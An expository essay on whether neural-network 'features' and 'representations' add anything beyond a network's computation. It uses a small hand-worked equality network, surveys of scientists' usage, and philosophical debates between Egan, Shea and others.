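# Whether a neural network's features are part of its computation or something further

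## What a network computes and what a feature claim says about it

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. It works in stages, each of which multiplies the numbers by fixed factors, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. The networks behind current chatbots have billions of these factors. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, set them by adjusting them little by little until the outputs were good enough. Engineers can therefore list every operation such a network performs on a given text and still be unable to explain why the operations yield a sensible answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies the insides of trained networks to find that explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys its use in AI safety, where researchers hope to find things in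 a model's internals, such as deception, that its outputs do not show.

Researchers in this field usually report their findings by saying that a network represents the colour red, detects dog heads, or uses a feature such as sameness or Arabic text. None of these words occurs in the list of operations, and it is not obvious whether they describe something the list leaves out or only redescribe what is in it. The dispute is hard to follow in a model with billions of factors, where nobody has the whole list in view, so it is better to start with a network of thirteen numbers.

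### A network with thirteen numbers

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, wrote out a network by hand for a task used to study animal and infant minds. An experimenter shows two pairs of objects, and the subject has to judge whether both pairs exhibit the same relation. The answer is "same" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "different" if they match in only one. The psychologist David Premack introduced a well-known version in 1983. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at the task, but pigeons so far have not. Psychologists have treated it as a test of abstract thought because the subject must compare two relations, not just two objects.

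The network has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each either 0 or 1. Let the first two stand for two shapes (1 for a square, 0 for a diamond) and the last two for two faces (1 for smiling, 0 for frowning). From these the network computes four further numbers:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)
- h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

ReLU is a function that leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one by 0. Each of the four numbers is the value of a unit (or "neuron"), and a row of units computed in the same step is a layer. Layers between input and output are "hidden". The fixed factors are the weights: h₁, for example, has the weights 1, −1, 0 and 0 on the four inputs. A second hidden layer takes the first as its input:

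- g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)
- g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
- g₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂)
- g₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

The output is ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄). An output of 0 means "same", and anything above 0 means "different".

The input (1, 1, 1, 0) represents two squares, then a smiling and a frowning face. Both h₁ and h₂ are 1 − 1 = 0, and h₃ is 1 − 0 = 1. Before ReLU, h₄ is −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the first hidden layer holds (0, 0, 1, 0). In the second layer, ReLU turns g₁ from −1 into 0, g₂ is 1, g₃ is 0 and g₄ is 1, which gives (0, 1, 0, 1). The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, or "different", which is correct because the shapes match but the faces do not.

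The input (1, 0, 0, 1) represents a square and a diamond, and a frowning and a smiling face. Here h₁ and h₄ are 1, while h₂ and h₃ are both −1 before ReLU and 0 after it, so the first hidden layer holds (1, 0, 0, 1), the same as the input. In the second layer, the two mismatches cancel in g₁ and g₂, which are both 1 − 1 = 0, while g₃ and g₄ are both 1, giving (0, 0, 1, 1). The last sum is −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98, which ReLU makes 0, so the answer is "same". This is correct too, because both pairs mismatch. Without the minus signs on the last two weights, the output would be 1.98 and the answer would be wrong.

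Let p be h₁ + h₂, which always equals the size of the gap between x₁ and x₂, and let q be h₃ + h₄, which always equals the size of the gap between x₃ and x₄. The output is then ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q). When exactly one pair matches, its gap is zero and the output is a hundredth of the other gap, which is positive. When neither pair matches, the expression inside the ReLU is normally negative, so the output is zero. The larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which has eight inputs and three shapes coded by arbitrary numbers, follows the same formula.

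The network gives the wrong answer for some inputs. With (200, 0, 1, 0), the gaps are 200 and 1, so both pairs mismatch and the task requires "same", but the output is 199 − 198 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "different". Geiger and colleagues built the network for inputs of 0 and 1, so this isn't a flaw in their example. Every multiplication and addition is correct, and the answer is a mistake only relative to the task.

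### Activations and directions

An activation is the list of numbers a network holds at one point in its computation for one input. For the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the activation of the first hidden layer is (0, 0, 1, 0). The activations change from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same.

We can treat a layer's four activation values as the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed weighted sum of those values, which anyone can compute for any input. The direction (0, 0, 1, 1) gives h₃ + h₄, which is 1 on both of the inputs above and 0 whenever the faces match. Unit g₄ computes exactly this sum. The direction (0, 0, 1, −1) gives h₃ − h₄, which is 1 on the first input and −1 on the second, so it separates "smiling, then frowning" from "frowning, then smiling". No unit in the network computes this difference, and the output cannot depend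 on it, because every unit in the second layer puts the same weight on h₃ as on h₄. An observer with access to the activation can still read the order of the faces from it.

Directions matter because trained networks are rarely as tidy as this one. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the same task, no sets of single units played the roles that h₁ to h₄ play here, but combinations of units did after the researchers rotated the axes of the layer's activation space. Much current work generalises from such cases, assuming that a direction can stand for a concept and that the weighted sum roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis and count it among the hypotheses that nobody has yet rigorously proven.

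### The claim that two units represent a match

Geiger and colleagues make a claim about the small network that goes beyond arithmetic, at least in its wording. They hold that hidden units 3 and 4 together represent sameness of facial expression, that is, whether the second pair match. To see what this might add, it helps to first say as much as we can about the two units without the word "represent".

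| Faces | x₃, x₄ | h₃, h₄ |
|---|---|---|
| both frowning | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| both smiling | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| smiling, frowning | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| frowning, smiling | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

The two units have equal values exactly when the two inputs are equal, and in that case both units are zero. This follows from the weights. The units also affect the answer. Overwriting h₃ with 0 while running the network on (1, 1, 1, 0) makes the whole second layer zero and changes the answer from "different" to "same". One can also show formally that the network as a whole has the causal structure of a simple logic circuit. These facts all belong to an operational description, which covers the network's arithmetic and causal steps but not what any of its states is about.

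The representational claim connects the two units with faces, which are outside the network. Philosophers call one end of this connection the vehicle and the other the content. The vehicle is the internal state or structure that does the representing, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. The content is the condition that the vehicle represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher for interpretability researchers, gives the example of a map, where the lines on the paper are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In the equality network, the vehicle is the joint state of h₃ and h₄, and the content is that the two faces match, or that they do not.

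Williams and colleagues point out that machine-learning papers also use "representation" more loosely, for any activation pattern in the middle of a network, whatever its role. In that sense, (0, 0, 1, 0) is a representation by definition. The dispute is only over the narrower sense, in which a representation has content.

Geiger and colleagues explicitly assume that the inputs and the output already have content. Once someone stipulates that x₃ stands for a face, the units between input and output, including units 3 and 4, get their content from their place in the computation. They treat a three-year-old who passes the test the same way, assuming that the child's senses have already registered the faces and asking only about the states in between. The claim about units 3 and 4 is therefore conditional, and it leaves open how anything in the system comes to be about faces in the first place.

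Accepting the claim lets a person assess whether the units represent the faces correctly. If an experimenter overwrites h₃ with 0 although one face smiles and the other frowns, a person who accepts the claim can say that the units now misrepresent the faces. The operational description is only that h₃ is 0 and the output is 0. Researchers disagree about whether calling this a misrepresentation records a fact about the network or a habit of the people describing it. Barez and colleagues list a similar question among the open problems of their field. They note that labelling a unit "borzoi detector" may reflect a subjective human choice, and that several explanations of one behaviour can fit the same causal evidence.

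### Three things that "something further" could mean

The question of whether the representational claim implies an entity beyond what the network computes can be read in at least three ways, and answering one reading settles little about the others.

The question may be about parts, in which case "the network has a sameness feature" would mean that the network contains some component besides its units and weights. The equality network has thirteen values (four inputs, eight hidden units, one output) and thirty-six weights, counting the zeros, and no other components. Researchers who use "feature" for something inside a network do not usually mean an extra component. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) records several things the term is used for, including a single neuron, a direction and a node in a circuit, all of which are internal units that an experimenter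 can alter. A direction is a combination of activation values, and it is not an extra component, just as the average height of a school class is not an extra pupil. Which combinations should count as a network's own parts is a separate question, and it is contested for large trained networks.

The question may instead be about a relation between an internal state and something outside the network. For example, a woman becomes an aunt when her sister has a child, but no examination of her body would reveal the change. Likewise, an inventory of the ink on a map can be complete without including which country the map shows.

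A person can deny the extra part and still accept the extra relation. If the inputs x₃ and x₄ are connected to a camera that reports 1 for a smiling face and 0 for a frowning one, then on the view of Geiger and colleagues, units 3 and 4 represent whether two expressions match. If the same inputs are then connected to a device that reports 1 for an arrow pointing up and 0 for an arrow pointing down, the weights stay the same, and so do the thirteen values for any given input. Yet the units now have to do with arrows, and someone who accepts the relation will say that their content has changed while the parts of the network have not. Someone who rejects the relation can say instead that the inputs have a different cause and that people will find a different label convenient. Both can agree on all the network's parts and weights. Those who accept the relation may disagree about whether it consists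 in correlation, causal role, the history of the system, or something that none of these supplies.

The third reading concerns the concept itself, here the sameness that two units are said to represent. Philosophers call things like sameness and numbers abstract objects. Sameness has no location in the network, and it is not any particular pair of faces, since endless other pairs exhibit it too. Philosophers were disputing whether abstract objects exist long before there were neural networks, and someone can accept that units 3 and 4 are related to the faces in front of the camera without taking a side in that dispute.

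Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge that can be identified across contexts, whether or not humans have a word for it. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts and causally affects the presence or expression of a concept. The structure consists of ordinary activation values, and the prediction and causal effect are relations. A researcher can apply this definition without deciding what kind of thing a concept is.

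## Studies of usage: what researchers mean by "feature" and "represent"

Philosophers who write about representation often assume that scientists use the word in a settled sense. In a podcast transcript published by The Transmitter (2025), the philosopher Luis Favela recalled hearing colleagues say that everyone knows what neuroscientists mean by it. He and another philosopher, Edouard Machery, tested this by surveying psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers about how they would describe brain activity (Favela and Machery, 2023, *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*). They did not recruit computer scientists, so the results bear on artificial networks only indirectly. But a neuroscientist can describe a neuron's recorded activity only in terms of causes or say what it is about, and an interpretability researcher has the same choice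 when describing an activation.

### A survey of brain researchers

Favela and Machery sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and advertised on blogs, mailing lists and social media. The survey was completed by 736 people. The analysis excluded the small group of cognitive scientists and people who could not say what the survey had been about, among others. The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests imply that about 520 people remained, divided fairly evenly among the three disciplines.

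Participants read about an experiment in which people look at pictures, mainly of faces and houses, while researchers record from the fusiform face area, a brain region known for its response to faces. They then rated six descriptions of the recorded activity on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). Three descriptions imply that the activity stands for something: it represents, is about, or identifies the stimulus. The two causal descriptions are that the activity responds to the stimulus and that it processes the stimulus. The sixth is that it carries information about the stimulus.

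When asked directly, a very large majority in all three disciplines said that cognition involves representations. They were much less sure about the concrete case. Neuroscientists and psychologists accepted the two causal descriptions and the one about information, but on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity represents the stimulus. Their ratings of that claim clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two opposing groups. In each of the first three studies, the choice of wording accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the ratings.

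The four studies in the survey each dealt with a fact that might matter to whether something is a representation.

| Study | What the descriptions included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a single neuron, or a whole brain area | no significant difference |
| 2 | a response to faces only, or to houses as well | more agreement overall for faces only; for "represents", a clear but small effect among psychologists and no significant one among neuroscientists |
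| 3 | a mere correlation with faces, or also a role in a larger network | at most a slight effect overall, and none found for "represents" |
| 4 | an area that normally responds to faces and once responds to a house | neuroscientists and psychologists on average declined to call the response an error |

The fourth result surprised Favela and Machery, who had preregistered the opposite prediction. Most philosophers hold that a state counts as a representation only if it can misrepresent. A map can misrepresent a coastline, but tree rings carry information about a tree's age without being able to misrepresent it. If scientists see no error when a face area responds to a house, their concept of representation may be too loose to distinguish maps from tree rings.

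Favela and Machery acknowledge that the participants may instead have given uncertain answers because they thought this particular response wasn't a representation. That is hard to reconcile with the literature, since Pohl and colleagues (2026) describe the fusiform face area's response to faces as a classic example of representation in neuroscience. The participants' refusal to speak of error is weaker evidence. A single response to a house could be noise, and a scientist might not call noise a mistake but would still call a systematic mismatch one.

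In *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, the philosopher Baker finds the evidence of uncertainty compelling but objects to Favela and Machery's term for the wide use of the concept, "mainstream representationalism". He argues that a widely used word is not yet a doctrine when nobody knows what its users are committed to. He also questions the third study, which described a function as a causal contribution to a larger system. Many philosophers tie representation to function in another sense, the effect for which evolution or learning preserved a part, as pumping blood is the function of the heart. Baker says readers of a short description may confuse the two senses, and he proposes follow-up studies that vary how large and how evolutionarily old the surrounding brain process is. Without those studies, we don't know whether a function of the second kind would make scientists more willing to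 speak of representation.

### What "feature" denotes in interpretability papers

For artificial networks, the evidence about usage comes mainly from definitions in papers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists neurons, directions, circuit nodes and dictionary elements among the things that researchers call features, and describes dictionary elements as the dominant current usage. A circuit is a subset of a network's computational steps that together produce some behaviour. Dictionary elements come from a sparse autoencoder, a second model trained on the network's activations. It learns many directions, each of which is a dictionary element, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Williams and colleagues point to another usage, in which a feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment.

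Writers can easily slide between these usages. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2022 paper for the usage in which the neuron itself is the feature, but the passage they quote is about whether "individual neurons correspond to natural 'features' in the input". There, the feature is something in the input to which a neuron may correspond.

The equality network from the previous section shows what a speaker must accept under each usage. Its units h₃ and h₄ are both 0 when the two faces match, and one of them is 1 when the faces differ.

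| What "feature" denotes | Example in the equality network | What the speaker is committed to |
|---|---|---|
| a neuron | h₃ | an internal state |
| a direction | h₃ + h₄ | an internal state |
| a dictionary element | a direction that a sparse autoencoder learned from the activations | an internal state, as a second model breaks it down |
| a circuit node | g₄, as a step towards the answer | an internal state with a causal role |
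| a structure that predicts and affects a concept | h₃ + h₄, for "the faces differ" | an internal state, a correlation and a causal effect |
| a property of the input | that the faces differ | a condition outside the network |
| a match between an internal state and an outside condition that the network exploits | h₃ and h₄, together with the condition that the faces differ | a vehicle and its content |

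The last row follows Williams and colleagues, who say explicitly that explaining a network by its features means explaining it by representations in the philosophical sense. Joshi and colleagues instead define a feature, for their purposes, as any subspace of a representation space, such as a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart through the origin. Whether a given subspace means anything is then a separate empirical question. On this definition, every network has features, because every activation space contains infinitely many subspaces.

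The fifth row gives Barez and colleagues' definition, which requires both prediction and causal effect. The direction h₃ − h₄ predicts the order of the faces but has no effect on the answer, so it counts as a feature under Joshi and colleagues' definition but not under this stricter one. The unit h₃ alone is harder to classify. It is 1 exactly when a smiling face precedes a frowning one, and overwriting it can change the answer, but the answer is only ever "same" or "different". Barez and colleagues expect an intervention on a feature to influence the behaviour associated with its concept, and the network has no behaviour specific to "smiling, then frowning". Someone has to decide which behaviour counts before the definition can be applied to h₃.

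This definition does not seem to commit its users to the view that features have content. It relates an internal state to a concept, which is something beyond the activation values, but it does so through prediction and causal effect, and an operational description can include both once someone has labelled the inputs. The definition also has no condition for error. If a structure is active when its concept is absent, it predicts the concept a little less well, but nothing in the definition makes that activation false. Elsewhere Barez and colleagues are less neutral, and say that "feature" covers any "model representation corresponding to a human-interpretable concept". That wording attributes content to features only if "representation" is meant in the narrow sense rather than the loose one.

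Researchers have found a direction in language models that steers them towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues warn that this direction may not be the only way the models encode refusal, since researchers may not have identified other structures with a causal role.

### How strongly papers word their findings

Researchers may define a term one way and use it another way when they report results. Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study in which they graded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers on the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first rung is for claims that two things go together, the second is for claims that changing one changes the other, and the third is for claims about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. They graded each claim once for the method behind it and once for its wording, and treated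 words such as "encodes", "represents" and "computes" as marks of the third rung.

By this measure, the wording was stronger than the method supported in 99 of 185 usable claims, or 53.5%. In 23 of those 99, the gap was two rungs, as when a paper shows only that a property can be predicted from activations and concludes that the model encodes it. The share was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain the mismatch.

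These figures are rough. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the primary annotations, and seven models agreed moderately on how to grade the wording (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting gaps that rested only on conventional phrases, the share fell to 47%. They also note that authors often write "encodes" when they mean only "is decodable from". The grading assigns a strong meaning to words that, if Favela and Machery are right, many scientists use without a definite one. The study therefore measures how far a reader could be misled, but gives little evidence of what the authors believed.

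Claims on the third rung are still causal. For example, "If h₃ had been 0 on this input, the answer would have been 'same'" doesn't mention faces. A paper could close every gap that Joshi and colleagues counted without showing that a state has content.

### Labels and levels of description

In a section titled "Interpretation vs. Truth: The Ontology Question", Barez and colleagues ask what it means to understand a network mechanistically. Besides the subjective labels mentioned earlier, they point to the choice of a level of abstraction. Researchers can explain the same circuit by how attention moves information between words or by a simpler factorisation of the weights, depending on their priorities. An explanation can therefore be intuitive and fit the observations without fully capturing the computation. They ask, without answering, how confident anyone can be in one description when several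 fit, and whether researchers should expect a unique correct one.

This combines two problems that are worth separating. Choosing a level of abstraction would be a problem even if nobody mentioned content. For example, one can correctly describe the equality network by its thirteen values or by the two gaps p and q. Williams and colleagues defend a pluralist answer. They argue that, just as biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one, researchers should judge a breakdown of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

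Pluralism about levels does not settle what to call a state. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a feature that researchers label "honesty" because it separates honest texts from dishonest ones. If the honest texts were also more formal, "formality" would fit equally well. Testing the feature on honest but informal texts could rule out one of the labels, so the choice is not simply a matter of taste. But the test shows only which outside property the state tracks, so it will not persuade someone who doubts that tracking amounts to content.

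Joshi and colleagues also distinguish two standards for explanations. An explanation is ontologically faithful if it describes what is really there, and instrumentally adequate if it serves its purpose, such as predicting or steering a model. In their view, interpretability researchers often implicitly claim that their explanations are faithful but show only that they are adequate.

### Whether the vagueness does harm

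The philosophers Nina Poth and Annika Schuster compared how "representation" is used in AI, cognitive science and the philosophy of scientific models. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary in *Intro to the Symposium*, they argue that the AI concept differs fundamentally from the other two in what content representations have, whether they can misrepresent, and how they are used. If so, nobody can apply a conclusion about mental representation to a network just because both fields use the word.

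The definitions above support Poth and Schuster on error, since the one from Barez and colleagues does not allow for it. The contrast is less clear if we compare AI researchers with working neuroscientists instead of with philosophical accounts of neuroscience. The neuroscientists Favela and Machery studied were also reluctant to speak of error. Telling them that a larger network used the brain area made no detectable difference to whether they said the area represented faces, whereas Barez and colleagues require a causal effect. At least one AI definition is therefore stricter about use than the standard these neuroscientists seem to apply.

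In their 2023 article, Favela and Machery think the imprecision could be harmful. Their example is a dispute over brain scans. Areas for movement and perception become active when people think about certain concepts. Some researchers take this activity to be part of how the brain represents the concepts, while others call it incidental. Favela and Machery doubt that more scans can settle the dispute while it is unclear what would make the activity a representation. They are neutral on whether to reform the concept of representation or drop it. Baker hopes for reform, and would reserve the word for cases where the evidence supports more than a causal role.

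In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa reply to such critics that ambiguity is a sign of science in progress. On Sprevak and Fallon's summary, they argue that an open concept gives neuroscientists options when they build theories, and that philosophers should not fix one meaning before anyone knows what successful explanations of cognition will look like. Favela and Machery have since moved some way towards this view. According to the episode page for Brain Inspired's *BI 213 Representations in Minds and Brains*, their follow-up piece suggests that differing uses may be acceptable and may even help communication between disciplines. The group essay *What are we talking about?* describes a wide range of uses. In the weakest, neural activity only has to correlate with a stimulus, while in the strongest, the brain needs a model of the world that it can use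 offline.

The defence works best when a paper states its evidence alongside the word. If a paper reports that h₃ − h₄ predicts the order of the faces but has no effect on the answer, also calling it a feature does not mislead the reader. But a reader told only that the network "has a feature for the order of the faces" may wrongly conclude that the network uses it.

Studies of usage can establish what speakers commit themselves to, but not what a network contains. Eighteenth-century chemists could have all agreed that "phlogiston" meant a substance released by burning, and wood would still have contained none. Similarly, some of the states researchers study could have content even if the researchers are unsure what "represents" means.

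## Philosophical argument: whether content explains anything or is only a gloss

Even if some internal states have content, mentioning it may not help explain what the system does. The philosopher Frances Egan argues that it doesn't, at least in computational theories of the mind. In her view, scientists can still say that a brain cell represents an edge, but this is a gloss that helps people see how the explanation relates to ordinary life, and the explanation would be complete without it.

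### Egan's argument

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, reconstructs Egan's argument to rebut it. According to Egan, a computational theory specifies the mathematical function that a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the internal states that realise the function's arguments and values. The theory also specifies which internal states normally vary with which properties of the surroundings, and so shows why computing the function is useful there. Egan calls all of this the theory proper and holds that it is enough to explain why the system succeeds at its task and why it occasionally fails.

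Her example is a filter from David Marr's theory of vision, which computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian. Roughly, the filter smooths an image and then compares each point with its neighbours. In one dimension, and without the smoothing, it adds the brightness of the two neighbours and subtracts twice the point's own brightness. A row of brightness values 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8 then gives 0, 6, −6, 0 for the four inner points. The change from 6 to −6 marks the jump in brightness, which in ordinary surroundings is often the edge of an object.

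Vision scientists therefore say that the filter's output represents edges. But if the same filter received air-pressure readings from a microphone, it would mark sudden changes in pressure, and there would be no edges for it to represent. It would still compute the same function through the same arithmetic steps. Egan concludes that content can change while the computation stays the same.

Egan sets two conditions that content would have to meet to belong to the theory proper. First, scientists would have to sort internal states partly by content, so that a change of content made a difference to the system itself. Second, a natural relation, independent of anyone's purposes, would have to tie a state to what it is about. Egan thinks neither condition holds. Scientists sort states by the function they compute, and they choose a content that suits their readers. For example, some brain cells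 respond to faces, but also to face-like shapes and to two dots above a curved line. Researchers write "face" because they and their readers want to understand face recognition.

This argument applies easily to the equality network. Its inputs could come from arrows as easily as from faces. They could also record whether each of two shops charges more than usual for bread and for milk, and units 3 and 4 would then register whether the shops match on milk. We don't have to think of the inputs as pairs, either. For inputs of 0 and 1, the network answers "same" exactly when the number of 1s is even. An engineer could therefore use it to check four-digit messages for damage, if the sender always chose the last digit to make the number of 1s even. Units 3 and 4 would then register whether the last two digits include an odd number of 1s, and the engineer would have no reason to mention a relation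 between relations.

Geiger and colleagues can accept all this, since they stipulate what the inputs stand for and derive the content of the other units from that. Egan could accept the derivation but reply that the stipulation introduces the gloss.

Egan does not need an extra part, one of the three further things that a representational claim might posit. She accepts relations between internal states and the outside world, but only as facts about what varies with what, and she does not think the theory needs aboutness as a further relation. Her view allows more when it comes to abstract objects. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito, 2020) describes this kind of position as one on which the contents that matter for explanation are mathematical. The filter's states stand for numbers, whatever else people take them to stand for. Egan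 is therefore committed to numbers and functions about as much as a physicist is.

### Content as a relation that the system exploits

Nicholas Shea, a philosopher on the realist side, argues that an explanation of something that involves the outside world has to mention the outside world. The arithmetic is enough to explain why the network's output was 0.01. But if a robot uses the network to sort pictures of faces and keeps getting it right, we may want to know why it succeeds, and its success depends partly on what the faces are like.

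His account has two main ingredients, and Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, and Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, both draw on it. First, an internal state must bear a relation to something outside the system, and the system must exploit that relation to perform a task. Second, performing that task must be a function of the system, which means that learning, design or natural selection has stabilised it. The relation can be a correlation or a structural correspondence, as when the distances between internal states mirror the distances between places. Structural correspondences are easy to find, so Millière and Buckner stress that one counts only if the system's success depends on it.

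Shea thus holds that a relation between internal states and the world is real and explanatory. His account adds no part to the network and doesn't require a view on whether abstract objects exist.

### The disjunction problem

The account includes function because of what Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state is about whatever causes it. If dogs cause a certain state, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too, then the state is about dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light and is correct every time it occurs. It is hard to see how a state that can never be wrong represents dogs. Causation alone also doesn't single out the dog from the other links in the causal chain, such as the reflected light and the image on the retina.

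The equality network has a disjunction problem of its own. If we allow any numbers as inputs, it answers "different" exactly when one of the two gaps is more than 199 times the other. For inputs of 0 and 1, this is the same as saying that exactly one pair matches. But the network also answers "different" for the input (200, 0, 1, 0), where the gaps are 200 and 1 and neither pair matches. This answer is an error if "different" means that exactly one pair matches, but if it means that one gap is more than 199 times the other, the network is correct on this and every other input. Geiger and colleagues note the general difficulty that a description that reproduces all of a network's mistakes will fit it better than the algorithm the network was supposed to carry out. Anyone who speaks of misrepresentation therefore has to prefer the less accurate description.

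Function gives a reason for that preference. Millière and Buckner use the example of a frog in which flies and the occasional bee cause the same neural state. If natural selection kept the mechanism because it helped frogs catch flies, the state's function is to detect flies, and a response to a bee is a mistake. Likewise, Geiger and colleagues designed their network to compare relations, so its answer to (200, 0, 1, 0) is wrong.

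This works only if the history is specific enough. Suppose a training procedure had arrived at the same weights from examples containing only 0s and 1s. Every example would have fitted both descriptions, so the training could not have favoured either. We could appeal to the intentions of the people who labelled the examples, and Millière and Buckner allow that designers' intentions may fix the function of some artificial systems. Content would then depend on somebody's purposes, as Egan says. But the purpose a network was made for is a fact about its past that later readers cannot change, so content fixed this way is still quite different from a gloss.

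Landau and Keren see a similar gap in a prominent claim about large models. Huh and colleagues (2024) tested whether inputs that are close together in one network's activation space are also close together in another's. The agreement increased as models became larger and better, even between models for different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues proposed that the models are converging on a representation of a single underlying reality, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Landau and Keren reply that a similar arrangement of inputs in two networks doesn't settle what any state in either network is about. Gröger and colleagues (2026) also found that larger models can show more agreement by chance. When they corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, though some agreement on local structure remained.

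### Swampman

If content depends on history, two systems could be physically identical and still differ in content. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being. The copy, Swampman, walks and talks like an ordinary person, but he has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything. Theories that tie content to evolutionary history imply that none of his brain states is about anything, which is hard to believe of someone who seems to hold a normal conversation.

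Shea accepts part of this result. He says that a newly formed Swampman has no settled content but begins to acquire it as he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and settles into patterns that work. Evolution is therefore only one of the histories that can ground content. This matters for artificial networks, which have a history of training or design rather than evolution.

A random number generator could also happen to print the equality network's thirty-six weights, producing a swamp version of the network. It would give the same answers as the original and react the same way to every intervention. On Shea's account, however, its units would have no content until someone kept and used the network because its answers were right, so examining the weights alone cannot show whether the units have content.

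One objection is that content cannot explain activations or outputs if it makes no difference to them. This seems right for a single output, because the arithmetic already explains it. But the network's history explains why a network with these weights exists and stays in use. Similarly, a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery burn in the same way, but the difference in their origins matters when explaining why there are banknotes.

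### A defence of content based on face cells

Heemskerk accepts Egan's two conditions and argues that a study of face recognition meets them. Chang and Tsao (2017) recorded from cells in the brains of macaques. They marked landmarks by hand on 200 pictures of faces, and from these they derived 25 numbers for a face's shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture and hue of the skin. Each cell's response was roughly a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, and the weights differed from cell to cell. Some cells responded mainly to shape, others mainly to appearance. Chang and Tsao could use the recordings to reconstruct, with high accuracy, the face the monkey had seen.

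Heemskerk points out that both types of cell compute the same function, a weighted sum. The study distinguishes them by whether they deal with shape or appearance, which are properties of the external face. He therefore concludes that these scientists sort internal states by content.

Egan has a good reply to this step. Units h₁ and h₃ of the equality network also compute the same kind of function, but their weights differ, and on the input (1, 0, 0, 0) h₁ is 1 and h₃ is 0. We can tell them apart without mentioning shapes or faces. Heemskerk anticipates this reply and answers that the weights look arbitrary until we know which external properties they apply to, and that face recognition therefore remains unexplained. But Egan's theory proper already records which states vary with which external properties.

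His answer is stronger for brains than for artificial networks. Chang and Tsao got the 50 numbers by measuring the pictures, so they could not state the cells' function without referring to faces. An artificial network's inputs are already numbers, so we can state its function before knowing where those numbers come from.

Heemskerk also has to show that a change of content would change the system itself. He imagines that all faces become flat but each emits its own sound, and that the cells that responded to shape now respond to sound. Either the animal can no longer recognise faces, or it recognises them by a different strategy. He counts both as changes to the system, because he defines such a change as one in what the system does with respect to a given capacity or how it does it.

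Moving the equality network from faces to prices would also count, since the network would no longer compare faces, but only because we described the capacity as comparing faces. If we had described it as comparing inputs, the move would not have changed the capacity. Heemskerk acknowledges that his defence is for capacities that involve external things. It therefore supports Shea's starting point, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks the description of the capacity is itself part of the gloss.

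His treatment of the second condition is more useful for studying networks. He proposes two limits on content that do not depend on readers' interests. A state can be about something only if earlier stages can detect it and later stages can decode it. Karen Neander's example of the first limit is "grue", a made-up property that things have if they are green and seen before 2040, or blue and seen after. A grue detector would need a clock, so an eye without one cannot be detecting grue. The second limit rules out the order of the faces as content in the equality network, because an observer can read that order from h₃ and h₄ but the next layer cannot.

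These limits show how much Egan's argument depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The weights alone fit faces and prices equally well. If the system includes a camera that detects smiles, prices are ruled out, but other interpretations remain. The camera might respond just as well to a drawing of a smile, for example, and Heemskerk accepts that some indeterminacy will always remain. He also concedes a lot to Egan by treating the statement that Chang and Tsao's cells represent faces as a gloss, because they define "shape" precisely but never define "face". Chang and Tsao also suppose that later brain areas decode the cells as they did, which he notes needs further testing.

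### Representation as a modelling strategy or a fiction

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond asks what the notion of representation enables scientists to do. He answers that it lets them use the structure of one domain as a model of another. He thinks that philosophers have been asking the wrong question. They assume that scientists' explanations in terms of representation work by attributing a special property to the brain, and then they try to define that property.

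If you found an unfamiliar computer on a beach, you would probably think of its electrical impulses as 1s and 0s, guess that some part was an AND gate, and check whether it behaved like one. Similarly, researchers worked out what the gears did in the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical relationships, by describing them in terms of the sun and the moon. Richmond thinks neuroscientists do the same when they use relationships in the environment as models of the brain's causal structure. Their success depends on how accurate the models are.

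Richmond considers himself a realist because he thinks these explanations can be true and the brain states they mention exist. He compares the explanations to an ecologist's claim that fish populations changed because the number of trees declined. That claim can be true even if biologists cannot say what all fish, or all trees, have in common. On his account of misrepresentation, scientists who call a response to a non-face an error are setting it aside as a departure from the causal pattern they are studying, as mineralogists do when they call a crystal imperfect.

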